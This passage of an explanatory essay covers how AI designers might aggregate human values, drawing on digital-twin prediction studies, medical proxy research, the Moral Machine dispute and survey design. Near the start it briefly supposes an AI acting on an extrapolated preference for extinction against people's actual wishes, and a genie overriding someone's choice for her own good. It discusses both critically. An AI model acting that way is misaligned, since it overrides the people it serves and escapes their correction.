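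It is more troubling for everybody else. If careful reasoning from common intuitions can lead one intelligent person to favor extinction, an AI might predict that it would lead many others to the same view, and act on that view on behalf of people who would be horrified by it. Baum admits that nobody knows whether Benatar is an outlier.

Yudkowsky's plan includes some protection against this. He would require much more agreement and predictability before the AI pursued a specific goal than before it heeded a warning. For example, if our distant descendants would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't follow, that may be a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but it is a poor reason to fill our lives with them. "Have no more children" sounds like a warning, but it would still need strong consensus, because Yudkowsky requires more consensus for warnings that would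 rule out more of the future, and this one would rule out nearly all of it.

### Using only what the procedures agree on

A designer who can't choose between idealisations could run several and keep the judgments they all produce. The two versions of the car owner disagree about swerving into a bystander. They agree that the car should swerve if the pavement is empty, and that it should hit the smaller group if it must hit one of two groups already in the road. The designer could record those shared judgments as the owner's and either leave the bystander case open or use what the owner says about it today.

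Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of Yudkowsky's proposal, applies a similar rule across people. The AI would act only to the extent that most people's idealised selves would predictably want the same thing, such as not being turned into paperclips. This rule for combining people's views can hide disagreement between the possible idealised versions of a single person. An AI that idealised each person only once could find them nearly unanimous, even if they would have disagreed after considering the arguments in a different order.

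Agreement between procedures is a better guide than any single procedure, but it is easiest to find where people needed little help and hard to find in difficult cases. It also depends on which procedures the designer includes. If six idealisations out of ten favour swerving, the designer could turn that into a minority by adding three variants of the procedures that oppose it, so the count means very little. Unanimity is harder to manufacture, but one absurd procedure, such as the potted plant, is enough to prevent it. Somebody has to decide which procedures are absurd, and in less obvious cases that is an ethical decision.

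A person can help work out her own idealised view if it is close to what she already thinks. If she accepts a correction once someone explains it, there is little doubt that the corrected view is hers. Shemmer suggests a looser limit for an adviser, who should give only advice that the person, or someone she has good reason to trust, could in principle see the point of. Yudkowsky thinks people should be stricter than that with one another. If someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, he thinks others should accept that decision, because people are too fond of running other people's lives for their own good. He makes an exception for something as powerful as a genie, which should not grant a disastrous wish just because the person ignored its warnings. A designer who accepts that exception may be right to protect the person, but is no longer reporting what that person thinks.

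## Letting a model or a proxy answer for someone

A researcher can predict what a woman would say today and then check the prediction by asking her, but nobody can check a prediction of what she would think after another fifty years of growing up. If predictions of what she would say today usually turn out right, a designer could use them for the questions she never answers.

Someone who answered a question every ten seconds for an eight-hour day would answer 2,880, and a popular chatbot probably receives more requests than that in a minute. Some of those whose views or interests might count can't answer even one question, because they are in a coma, have not been born yet, or are animals such as hens.

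### From an interview to an answer

A researcher can predict a person's answers by giving a language model information about her, such as an interview transcript or her answers to earlier surveys, and telling it to answer a new question as she would. If the answer isn't already in that information, the model has to combine what she said with what it has learned about people in general. If she mentions studying full time, for instance, it can infer that she probably has no boss. Inferences about ethics are less reliable. A woman who spent ten years nursing her father may think that children owe this to their parents, or may have concluded that nobody should have to do it.

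Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, tested how well a model could answer for 1,052 Americans. Each participant talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours about their life and opinions. They also answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, and answered them again two weeks later. The model's predictions matched participants' first answers 69% of the time. Participants' own second answers matched their first 81% of the time, so Park and colleagues divided 69 by 81 and reported a scaled accuracy of 85%.

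Scaling accounts for misses that occur because people change their answers. If a woman says in May that a chatbot should keep users' secrets and in June that it shouldn't, no single prediction can match both answers. But scaled accuracy can exceed 100%. Suppose she has a 90% chance of saying yes each time she is asked. Two of her answers will agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, whereas a model that always predicts yes will be right 90% of the time. Its scaled accuracy would be 90/82, or about 110%.

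Scaling also makes it easy to forget how well a researcher can do while knowing nothing about a person. In November 2026, Park and colleagues published a revised version of the study with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5:

| Source of the prediction | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| The commonest answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Model given demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
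| Model given the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predicting the most common answer for everyone has a scaled accuracy of 75%, which makes the original 85% look less impressive. The demographic facts hardly helped. With the interview and survey answers, the model closed about two-thirds of the gap between that method's accuracy and people's own consistency, so its predictions clearly reflected something about the individuals.

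### Digital twins

A digital twin is a model of a particular person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested twins of people who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. They invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects such as privacy, politics and hiring, and compared the people's answers with their twins' on 164 measures.

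Peng and colleagues scored each prediction by its distance from the real answer. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin predicts 6, the error is one-sixth of the scale and the score is 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748, and random answers averaged 0.629. The same language model scored 0.734 with no information about the person and 0.746 with 14 demographic facts, so adding the person's hundreds of other answers improved this measure very little.

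The twins were somewhat better at predicting how people differ from one another. Their answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with the real ones, compared with 0.15 for the model that had only demographic facts. But a correlation of 0.20 explains only about 4% of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues tried several other language models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation they got was 0.23.

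The twins' answers were less varied than people's on 154 of the 164 measures, so a designer who relied on them would find more agreement than there is. The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. They were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than the people they represented, so a company that used twins to survey public opinion on AI might overestimate support for it.

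Park and colleagues' newer results are better on several of these points. The spread of the predicted answers was 87% of the real spread, compared with 70% when the model had only demographic facts. The gaps in accuracy between income groups and between education groups were no larger than the gaps in how consistently people answered. But the model still exaggerated how closely attitudes follow ideology. The average correlation was 0.38 in its predictions and 0.26 in people's real answers, so it would tend to make a conservative who wants a more generous welfare state look more like other conservatives. In five games played for real money, no version of the model predicted people's choices better than guessing the average choice for everyone.

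The newer model probably explains some of the difference between the two studies, but the questions may explain some too. Park and colleagues predicted answers to a general survey, and participants had stated or hinted at their answers to about half of its questions in the interviews. Peng and colleagues asked about situations that the twins' data often didn't cover. An AI will often have to make decisions about such situations, so their test seems closer to how a designer would use twins. Researchers should repeat it with long interviews and a current model before giving up on the method.

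### Right about the population, wrong about its members

Suppose 60 of 100 people think a chatbot should report users who confess to a crime. A model predicts 60 yeses and 40 noes, matching the true totals, but assigns them to people at random. It will be right for roughly 60% of the people who say yes (36) and 40% of those who say no (16), or about 52 people in all. Predicting yes for everyone would get 60 right but would put support at 100%.

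Like randomised response, the random model is good enough for a single majority vote but not for a procedure that needs individual votes. It also fails if an AI is supposed to act on its own user's ethics.

Many impressive results are about averages. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes a comparison in which GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios had a correlation of 0.95 with human ratings. A model can achieve this by reproducing majority judgments, such as that injuring someone is worse than yelling at a waiter, even if it can't predict the views of people who disagree with the majority. Those are the views a designer would be most likely to get wrong.

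### Models and kidneys

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gave nine language models from 2024 and 2025 the same kinds of choices between kidney patients that people had made in the studies described earlier. In the easy cases, the models, like most people, preferred younger patients to older ones and light drinkers to heavy drinkers. When age and drinking conflicted, people tended to put age first, but many of the models put drinking first. Two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless of drinking or health.

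The models also showed much less disagreement and doubt than people did. In one set of 14 choices, people picked the less popular patient 17% of the time, but none of the eight models in that comparison did so more than about 6% of the time. When Dickerson and colleagues offered a coin flip, the models rarely chose it. Rewording the option as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference.

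Dickerson and colleagues also tested whether language models could predict a particular person's choices, rather than make their own. For each of 132 people who had made 40 choices, they showed the models 20 and had them predict the other 20. The language models were right 51% to 64% of the time, hardly better than without the examples. Two simple statistical models, fitted to the same 20 choices, were right 77% and 82% of the time. The examples evidently contained enough information for better predictions, but the language models failed to use it.

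Newer language models may make better use of information about a person. A designer who already has someone's answers to similar questions should still check whether a simple model fitted to those answers predicts well enough before paying for a digital twin.

Further training on people's choices raised one model's accuracy from 58% to 77%. It also taught the models to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips came where the person had made a choice, and they did not flip in more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had. A designer who looked only at how often the trained models flipped could easily overlook this mismatch.

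### Asking the family

Doctors have relied on human proxies for much longer. When a patient can't make decisions, doctors in many countries ask a relative to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard known as substituted judgment. Researchers test how well relatives do this by asking patients what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations and asking the relatives to predict their answers.

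In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) summarise their 2006 review of 16 such studies, which covered 2,595 pairs of patients and proxies. The proxies correctly predicted what patients wanted about 68% of the time. Proxies chosen by the patient did no better than those the law would appoint, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't make proxies more accurate. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists accuracy figures from 33% to 100% across studies, with a median of 71%.

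High agreement can be misleading here too. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 195 of 200 patients said they would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and their proxies also predicted that 195 would. The proxies were right about 96% of the patients, but they identified only one of the five who would refuse the drug and needed someone to say so.

Proxies are unreliable partly because they have wishes of their own. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* concludes that people believe they should follow their partner's wishes but can't entirely put their own aside. Stress may make proxies worse in a real emergency than in a study.

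The medical figures may also be a poor guide to how well proxies predict ethical views, because they mostly concern what patients want for themselves. A man may know that his wife would refuse a ventilator but not whether she thinks hospitals should ration them.

### Predicting a patient's choice

Shalowitz and colleagues also tried a crude rule based on American opinion polls. It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and will otherwise refuse it. In the cases where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the proxies 78.4%, even though the rule used no information about the individual patients' wishes.

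In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more refined version called a patient preference predictor. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, it would use large surveys to measure how preferences vary with traits such as age, education and religion, and then estimate what a particular patient would want. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke and colleagues built what they call the first such predictor to use machine learning. They used data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. Their models were correct up to 70.6% of the time, and all three versions were more accurate than the participants' own partners.

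Some critics object that even an accurate predictor would fail to respect the patient, because it would base her treatment on what similar people want instead of on her own values. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a language model trained on the patient's own data, such as her emails and medical records.

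Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that this doesn't solve the problem. If the patient once wrote that she would never want to live on a ventilator, her family should read the message itself and see when she wrote it, to whom, and whether she was joking. If she never wrote anything relevant, the model will fill the gap with what people in general want, written in her voice. Marchegiani would prefer a search tool that finds the patient's own statements and quotes them with dates and sources.

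This is a good argument for showing the evidence alongside any prediction. But Marchegiani's two cases leave out the many questions where a person's words suggest an answer without stating it. In Park and colleagues' interviews, people stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it in about four more. For those four in ten, quoting the relevant passages would help a family, but someone would still have to draw the inference, and a model might do it better than a distressed relative. Marchegiani's worry applies fully to the remaining half, where the model has little information about the person and its output should probably make that clear.

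Such predictions are also hard to check. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) points out that an unconscious patient can't confirm a prediction, and that one who recovers may have changed her mind because of the illness. Researchers therefore have to test predictors on healthy people's answers about hypothetical illnesses.

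AI designers are in a better position because they can still ask most of the people whose views they predict. A designer could ask each person a few of the predicted questions, chosen at random, and stop relying on the predictions for people whom the model often gets wrong. People could also correct a draft of their predicted views. Two commentators whom Earp and colleagues discuss suggest something similar for patients, where a predictor would draft a living will for the patient to edit.

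The corrections would also need interpreting. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people trained an AI agent to make medical decisions for them, and nine revised at least one of their stated preferences in the process. Some had changed their minds, but others were trying to steer the agent, so their revisions weren't simply reports of what they thought.

### Speaking for the future

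People who haven't been born yet leave no interviews or emails. In 1991 Bruce Tonn, an American policy researcher, proposed amending the US Constitution to create a Court of Generations, which would judge whether living people were endangering future generations. The court's members would serve as proxies for those future generations.

Researchers in Japan have tested a different kind of proxy in a programme called Future Design, led by the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo. In a laboratory experiment published in 2017, small groups chose between taking more money for themselves and leaving more for later groups. Groups with one member assigned to speak for the later groups chose the more generous option about 60% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Organisers have since used the idea in real towns. In Yahaba, for example, some residents discussed local policy as if they were living there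 in 2060, and they set quite different priorities from residents who spoke for the present.

These experiments show that the role changes what people choose, but not that it helps them predict what future people will think. In the laboratory, the later groups' interest was obvious, because more money is better than less. Outside the laboratory, someone planning a Japanese town in 1960 could safely have assumed that people in 2020 would want clean water, but would have had much more trouble guessing their views on same-sex marriage.

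If an AI helps bring up the next generation, their views will depend partly on what it teaches them. A proxy might correctly predict that they will approve of the AI's decisions, but the prediction would be poor evidence that the decisions were right, because a different AI might have raised people who approved of different decisions.

### A view or an interest?

Suppose a Jehovah's Witness who has always refused blood transfusions is unconscious and bleeding. If his daughter tells the doctors to give him blood, she may be right about his interest in staying alive, but she isn't reporting his view. Many proxies seem to answer this way. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of proxies focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference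 Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced proxies supported the idea of a predictor of patients' preferences, and the other five said they wouldn't use one because they had decided according to the patient's best interests.

A designer therefore has to tell proxies which of the two to report. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others ought to act on the answer. For an adult who had settled convictions before falling into a coma, the factual question has an answer, even if nobody can find it. For a newborn, it's hard to see what the answer could be, because the baby has never had values to apply. A proxy can still say that the baby has an interest in avoiding pain.

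Animals are like the baby in this respect, although researchers can learn a good deal about what they want. Hens about to lay will push through heavy doors to reach a nest. This sort of revealed preference is good evidence that a nest matters to the hen, but not that she thinks farmers ought to provide one. Perhaps the closest thing to an ethical view in another species comes from a 2003 experiment by Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal, in which capuchin monkeys often rejected a piece of cucumber after seeing another monkey get a grape for the same task. They may have objected to unfair treatment, or just been disappointed at not getting the grape.

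If a designer adds a proxy for hens to a vote on farming, the total will mix people's judgments about what is right with a report of what is good for hens. It may also count the hens' interests twice, since many voters will already have considered them. A designer who thinks the voters have neglected the hens might still want to include the proxy, but that choice would rest on the designer's own ethical view, which nobody would have measured.

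## Which answer counts when methods disagree

A designer who can question people directly doesn't need a proxy, but may get different answers from the same person. The environmentalist who drives fast gives one answer on a questionnaire and another by how she drives, and her car can follow only one of them. The best-documented dispute of this kind concerns the Moral Machine, a website where visitors judged accidents involving self-driving cars.

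### Forty million forced choices

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million choices from 233 countries and territories, collected on a website that shows a self-driving car that can't avoid killing someone. In one scenario, the car's brakes have failed. If it stays on course, it will kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it will kill the man, woman and boy riding in it. The visitor clicks on the outcome she prefers, and a full session has 13 such choices.

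The scenarios varied along nine dimensions: the number of victims, whether the car had to swerve, and whether the victims were humans or pets, young or old, male or female, fit or unfit, of high or low social status, passengers or pedestrians, and crossing legally or illegally. Awad and colleagues used conjoint analysis to estimate how much each dimension affected people's choices while the others varied. The probability of sparing younger characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing older ones. In a choice between the two, that means sparing the young about 75% of the time.

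The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors also tended to spare people who were crossing legally, and to favour women, fit people and people of high status. The results differed between countries. For example, the preference for the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a group that included most of Latin America. Visitors chose to take part, so they may not have been typical of their countries.

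These findings clashed with the only official guidelines at the time, issued in 2017 by a German ethics commission, which ruled out any distinction between victims based on personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues warned of a strong backlash the first time a self-driving car sacrificed a child, though they didn't argue that governments must follow public opinion.

### A third option

A visitor who thought gender should make no difference had no way to say so. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this mattered by surveying 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. They asked about one feature at a time, such as whether cars should kill elderly people to save children or the reverse. A random half had to pick one of the two. The others could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

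When people had to choose whom to save, their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's results, and 87.7% saved women over men. In a separate group that could also choose equal treatment, 97.9% did so. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random. If the groups were alike, at least 85% of people would save the women when forced to choose and treat both sexes equally when allowed to.

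Such a person's two answers are consistent. The first shows how she would break a tie if she had to use gender, and the second shows that she doesn't want gender to be used. The participants who would deny someone a kidney over one extra drink a week, but preferred to flip a coin, were in a similar position.

Bigman and Gray also asked 993 Americans which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One based its decisions only on features of the situation, such as the number of people in danger, and the other also used age, gender and status. The first car got 89.9% of the votes. The Moral Machine left out race, but Bigman and Gray argue that if its visitors had had to choose between black and white victims, the totals might have revealed a racial bias, and that this wouldn't mean people want to share the road with racist cars.

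### The missing word

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad and colleagues pointed out that the first two answers in Bigman and Gray's question contained the word "kill" and the third didn't. People may have chosen equal treatment partly because it sounded nicer. An equally accurate but much less appealing version of the third answer would say that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people".

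Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection. In another study, they told 843 Americans that under the third option the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. Awad and colleagues noted that on half of the questions, support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first study.

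They treated this drop as an effect of the wording, but the two studies also used different kinds of samples. The first used samples chosen to resemble the American and British populations, while the second recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk without trying to match the population. A better test would randomly assign people from a single sample to read "treat equally", the neutral version or "indiscriminately kill".

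Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from the Moral Machine itself. After 13 choices, visitors could open a page with a slider for each dimension. The age slider, for example, had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and the midpoint meant age should make no difference. The website set each slider to an estimate based on the visitor's choices, and the visitor could then correct it. More than 99% of those who saw the page moved at least one slider, which gave the researchers 585,531 sets of answers.

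Four strong preferences (for humans, for more lives, for the young and for people crossing legally) stayed strong on the slider. Four weak ones (for women, fit people, pedestrians and not swerving) stayed weak, and the most common answer on each was to treat both sides equally. The exception was status. Visitors' choices had favoured high-status people, but on the slider they most often said that status should make no difference. Awad and colleagues suggest that the choices revealed a bias that visitors would not have wanted a car to act on.

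The sliders' starting positions were based on people's choices, so the two measures are less independent than this comparison requires. Someone with no firm opinion might leave a slider alone or move it only slightly. About two-thirds of visitors did not move the least-adjusted slider. The researchers found the same pattern when they counted only sliders that people had moved. This partly addresses the problem, but the starting position could still influence where people moved a slider.

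Bigman and Gray were right that forced choices can't show whether people want a feature to count at all. Equality was the most common slider answer for gender and fitness, which supports their view, and Awad and colleagues conceded the point on status. But the reply showed that the size of a majority for equal treatment may depend on how a question describes equal treatment, and that many visitors still favoured the young when they could easily have chosen equality. The two sides therefore disagree less than their main figures suggest, except about age.

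### Equal treatment by what rule?

A car that has to hit one of two people can't follow an instruction to "treat both equally". In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue that most people who choose "treat both equally" want impartiality, meaning that the victims' personal characteristics shouldn't influence the decision. Impartiality rules out certain reasons for hitting someone but doesn't determine whom to hit, so the car also needs a decision rule.

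Suppose a car is heading towards a woman and could swerve into a man. Staying on course is impartial because it doesn't depend on gender, but the two have an equal chance of survival only if the car's path is chosen at random. With three people on one side and one on the other, choosing at random gives the group the same chance as the single person, which many people who like the idea of equality might reject. A survey that offers only "treat equally" groups all these opinions together.

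The researchers gave 102 people dilemmas about gender, status and age in which the third option was a definite rule: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. Participants chose staying on course 76% of the time it was offered, random choice 67% and alternation 61%. Some who chose staying on course may have cared less about impartiality than about not having a car swerve into anyone.

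The table shows how many people chose the impartial option in each version of the question:

| The impartial option | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|
| "Treat equally" (Bigman and Gray) | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Ignore personal features when deciding whom to kill (Bigman and Gray) | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Follow a definite rule (Paulo and colleagues) | 89.5% | 41.2% |

As the description becomes more concrete, the majority against considering gender shrinks a little, but the majority against considering age disappears. The samples differed, and the last was small, so the exact figures matter less than this contrast. A designer who asked almost any fair question would find that most people think cars should ignore gender, but could get either answer about age depending on the question.

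### What is next year worth?

Baum gives a more extreme example of methods disagreeing, which concerns how much people value the future. Economists express this as a discount rate. If someone thinks $100 now is as good as $120 in a year, her discount rate is 20%. If an amount X now is as good as a larger amount Y in n years, then:

discount rate = (Y / X)^(1/n) − 1

Baum cites a 2002 review of about 40 studies, in which estimates of people's discount rates ranged from −6% a year to infinity. A person with a negative rate values a later reward more than an immediate one, while a person with an infinite rate places no value today on a future reward.

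Some of this range clearly comes from the procedure. When researchers asked people what amount in 30 years would be as good as $100 today, the median answer was $10,000, which implies a discount rate of about 17% a year (100^(1/30) − 1). When they asked what amount today would be as good as $100 in 30 years, the median was $50, which implies about 2%. The questions differ only in which of the two sums people had to fill in.

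Another experiment involved a bicycle that would arrive late. People asked how much compensation they wanted for a nine-month delay gave a median of 250 florins. Others were asked how long they would wait in return for 250 florins, and their average answer was three weeks. Drawing attention to time can also change people's answers. People offered to pay about as much for a restaurant voucher they could use immediately as for one they couldn't use for six months, but people with the immediate voucher wanted $23 to accept a six-month delay.

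Differences in procedure explain only part of the range. The studies also covered money, health, pain and rice, with delays from hours to decades. Short delays produce enormous annual rates. Someone who prefers $10 today to $11 next week has a rate of at least 14,000% a year if she would make the same trade every week. People may also prefer money now because they expect inflation or doubt that the researchers will pay. In one study, the participants had lived through three-digit inflation and read a story in which the institution paying them was temporarily short of funds. No one can say exactly how much of the range each factor explains, but the experiments with 30-year sums and bicycles show that the way a question is asked can by itself change the answer severalfold.

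These studies are also weaker evidence about ethics than Baum's use of them suggests. Most asked people about their own money or health. Someone who can't wait for her own $100 may still think that a child born in 2100 matters as much as one born today, so her impatience isn't a valid measure of her view of future generations.

If a designer made that mistake anyway, the choice of question would greatly change how much the AI valued future lives. At the lower of the two rates from the 30-year questions, the AI would value about ten lives saved a century from now the same as one saved today, while at the higher rate it would take more than four million.

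### Can designers avoid the decision?

Baum uses disagreements like these to argue against designers who turn to social choice to avoid making ethical decisions. An AI needs a single answer to act on, so when two reasonable methods disagree, someone has to choose between them. Asking people which method they prefer would raise the same problem again, so the designer's choice helps determine what the AI does.

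One option is to choose the method that leads to the better result. Baum compares this to a "nudge", such as making everyone an organ donor unless they opt out. A designer who thinks cars should save energy could measure drivers' views with a questionnaire, and one who thinks they should be quick could use driving records. Drivers could choose the method themselves, but many would accept the designer's default. But the designer needs an opinion about speed and the environment to know which result is better, and consulting the public was supposed to make that opinion unnecessary.

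The argument works well against designers who hope to avoid ethics altogether. It is weaker against designers who consult people for the sake of fairness, because choosing between methods gives a designer much less power than choosing the answer. A designer who wanted cars to spare men over women would struggle to find a defensible method that supported this. A designer has more influence over the answer on age, but would still have trouble finding a majority for sparing the old. In Paulo and colleagues' study, everyone who rejected impartiality about age wanted to save the young.

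A designer can also prefer a method for reasons that don't depend on its result. Someone who wants to know whether people think gender should count has a good reason to include "it shouldn't count" among the answers, whatever she hopes they will say. She still has to decide what to measure, which can be an ethical decision. But people who disagree about whom a car should spare could agree that a survey ought to let them state their view.

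### Loaded questions

Designers may have worse reasons for choosing a method. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that they could write loaded questions or leave out answers they don't want. The Moral Machine dispute shows how effective this could be, although neither side seems to have intended to manipulate the results. A designer who wanted a mandate for sparing children could omit the option of treating everyone equally, or, if they wanted a mandate for equality, include that option but word it without "kill".

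Loaded questions are fairly easy to spot if the designer publishes them. It is harder to detect a designer who picks a defensible method for an indefensible reason, a case Baum also describes. Suppose a car company would rather protect its passengers than pedestrians, because the passengers are its customers. It knows from Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys that people call it moral for a car to sacrifice its passenger to save several pedestrians, but are much less keen on a law requiring it. The company could commission a fair survey about the law and publish every question, and nobody could tell from the survey that it had chosen the topic for its likely answer.

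An unscrupulous designer could manipulate a survey's results, then claim that the AI reflects the public's values because the company consulted the public. Baum compares this to the elections that authoritarian governments hold to look legitimate. Respondents can also manipulate the results by exaggerating, but each has less influence than the designer, who controls the question everyone answers.

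Baum concludes that designers need a separate ethical standard for telling good influences on people's views from bad ones, since moral education and propaganda both change views. They can't derive this standard from the public's combined view, because the standard affects that view. This seems right, but a modest standard might be enough for question design. For example, designers could require people on both sides of an issue to approve the wording before anyone answers. Supporters of sparing children would object to "treat equally" and their opponents would object to "indiscriminately kill", but both might accept something like Bigman and Gray's second version.

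### Comparing several methods at once

Psychologists have dealt with conflicting methods for much longer than AI designers have. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske (1959) proposed a test that is still widely cited, as Marsh et al. note. They observed that every score reflects both what the researcher wants to measure and the method used to measure it. To separate the two, a researcher has to measure several things, each by several methods.

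Suppose a researcher measures people's concern for future generations and their concern for equality, first with a questionnaire and then with choices between cases. She calculates how strongly the four sets of scores correlate. If the methods work, people who show a lot of concern for the future on the questionnaire should also show it in their choices. Campbell and Fiske illustrate the comparison with an invented set of correlations, which would look like this in her study:

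| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Future (questionnaire) with the same questionnaire again | 0.89 |
| Future (questionnaire) with future (choices) | 0.57 |
| Future (questionnaire) with equality (questionnaire) | 0.51 |
| Future (questionnaire) with equality (choices) | 0.22 |

The 0.89 measures reliability, while the 0.57 is evidence of validity because two different methods tend to identify the same people as caring most about the future. But people's scores for the future and equality correlate at 0.51 when both come from the questionnaire, and at only 0.22 when they come from different methods. Much of the apparent connection between the two concerns therefore comes from the questionnaire itself, perhaps because some people tick high numbers for everything.

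Campbell and Fiske set out four requirements. Different methods of measuring the same thing should agree to a useful degree. That agreement should be stronger than any correlation between different things measured by different methods, and stronger than the correlation between different things measured by the same method. Finally, the pattern of correlations among different things should be the same whichever method the researcher uses.

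Real measurements often failed. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings were quite reliable, so a researcher who relied on them alone could easily have thought she was measuring two related virtues, when the classmates may mostly have been recording whom they liked.

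A designer could use this test to find methods that don't measure what they are meant to measure. The test requires methods that are as independent as possible. The Moral Machine recorded the same people's nine preferences in two ways, through choices and sliders, but the website used people's choices to set their sliders. A new study could start every slider in a random position instead.

Two methods can correlate perfectly and still give different answers, because a correlation shows whether they put people in the same order. If everyone's discount rate were 15 percentage points higher by one method than by the other, the correlation would be perfect, but an AI would treat future generations very differently depending on which method it used. If two methods don't correlate, the test can't show which one is wrong, or whether they measure two different things that both matter.

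### Acting on what survives

A designer could follow only the results that stay the same when the method changes. This would settle several questions about whom a self-driving car should save. People favour humans over pets and more lives over fewer whether they answer by forced choice or with a slider, and in Bigman and Gray's first study, saving more lives was the only question on which equal treatment wasn't the most common answer. In every version of the question that allowed impartiality, a large majority chose to ignore gender.

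This approach makes it harder for a designer to get a preferred result by choosing a convenient method. It can also help even when it doesn't produce a full answer. The evidence on age doesn't settle whether a car should favour the young, but it doesn't support favouring the old, so the designer can rule that out.

When the methods disagree, the car still has to do something if it must hit either a child or a pensioner. If the designer's fallback is to ignore age, the people who wanted equality get what they wanted, and if it is to save the child, the other side does. The designer therefore has to justify the fallback on grounds that don't come from the survey, perhaps the reasonable principle that a public authority shouldn't rank its citizens' lives without a clear mandate.

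The designer also has to decide how different the methods must be. Ten forced-choice surveys with different pictures would probably give the same result about women and men, but they would all share the fault that Bigman and Gray found. Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods have different weaknesses, as when a question about policy and a set of individual cases support the same answer.

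### Choosing the method before the results

Committing to a method in advance stops a designer from trying several and reporting the one with the most convenient result. Bigman and Gray, for example, registered their rules for excluding inattentive participants before collecting data. These rules removed 647 people from the first study. Had they chosen whom to exclude afterwards, critics could have suspected them of dropping people whose answers they didn't like.

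Committing to a method in advance works best when nobody can predict the result. After the Moral Machine dispute, anyone planning a survey about self-driving cars can predict that forced choices will favour the young and that an option to "treat equally" will favour equality. A designer could therefore commit in advance to whichever method gives the result they want. The commitment would be more convincing if people who disagreed about age chose the method together, or if they agreed on a list of methods and picked one at random.

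All this gives the losing side less reason to think someone rigged the result, which matters a great deal if the reason for consulting people was fairness. It doesn't show that the chosen method is the right one.

### Letting people choose their own model

Each person could also decide which method represents her best. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried this in *WeBuildAI* with 412 Food Rescue, the Pittsburgh charity behind the food-donation project mentioned earlier. Its volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Staff decided which organisation got each donation, and 20% of the organisations were receiving 70% of the food. The charity wanted an algorithm that would share the food more fairly without making volunteers drive too far.

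The researchers began with 23 participants, including staff, volunteers, donors and people who worked for the receiving organisations. Each participant judged 40 to 50 pairs of organisations that differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty and when they last received a donation. A computer inferred weights for the factors from the answers. In a second session, participants wrote their own rules by giving points to each factor, and 13 people then judged another 50 to 100 pairs to update the computer's model.

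Fifteen participants completed the final comparison, between a model that the computer had learned and one that they had written themselves. The researchers showed each participant both models as graphs, labelled only X and Y, and went through the cases in which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Ten people chose the learned model and five chose the written one. Among the 14 people with complete data, the learned models matched participants' answers on 50 new pairs 83% of the time on average, and the written models 78%.

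That comparison favours the learned models, because it tests them on the same kind of question they learned from. One man, who ran a shelter and food pantry, recognised this problem in his own case. His learned model matched 90% of his answers and his written rules only 76%, but he chose the rules, so a designer who picked the more accurate model would have overruled him. He thought policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case decisions, and he didn't trust his own answers to the pairs.

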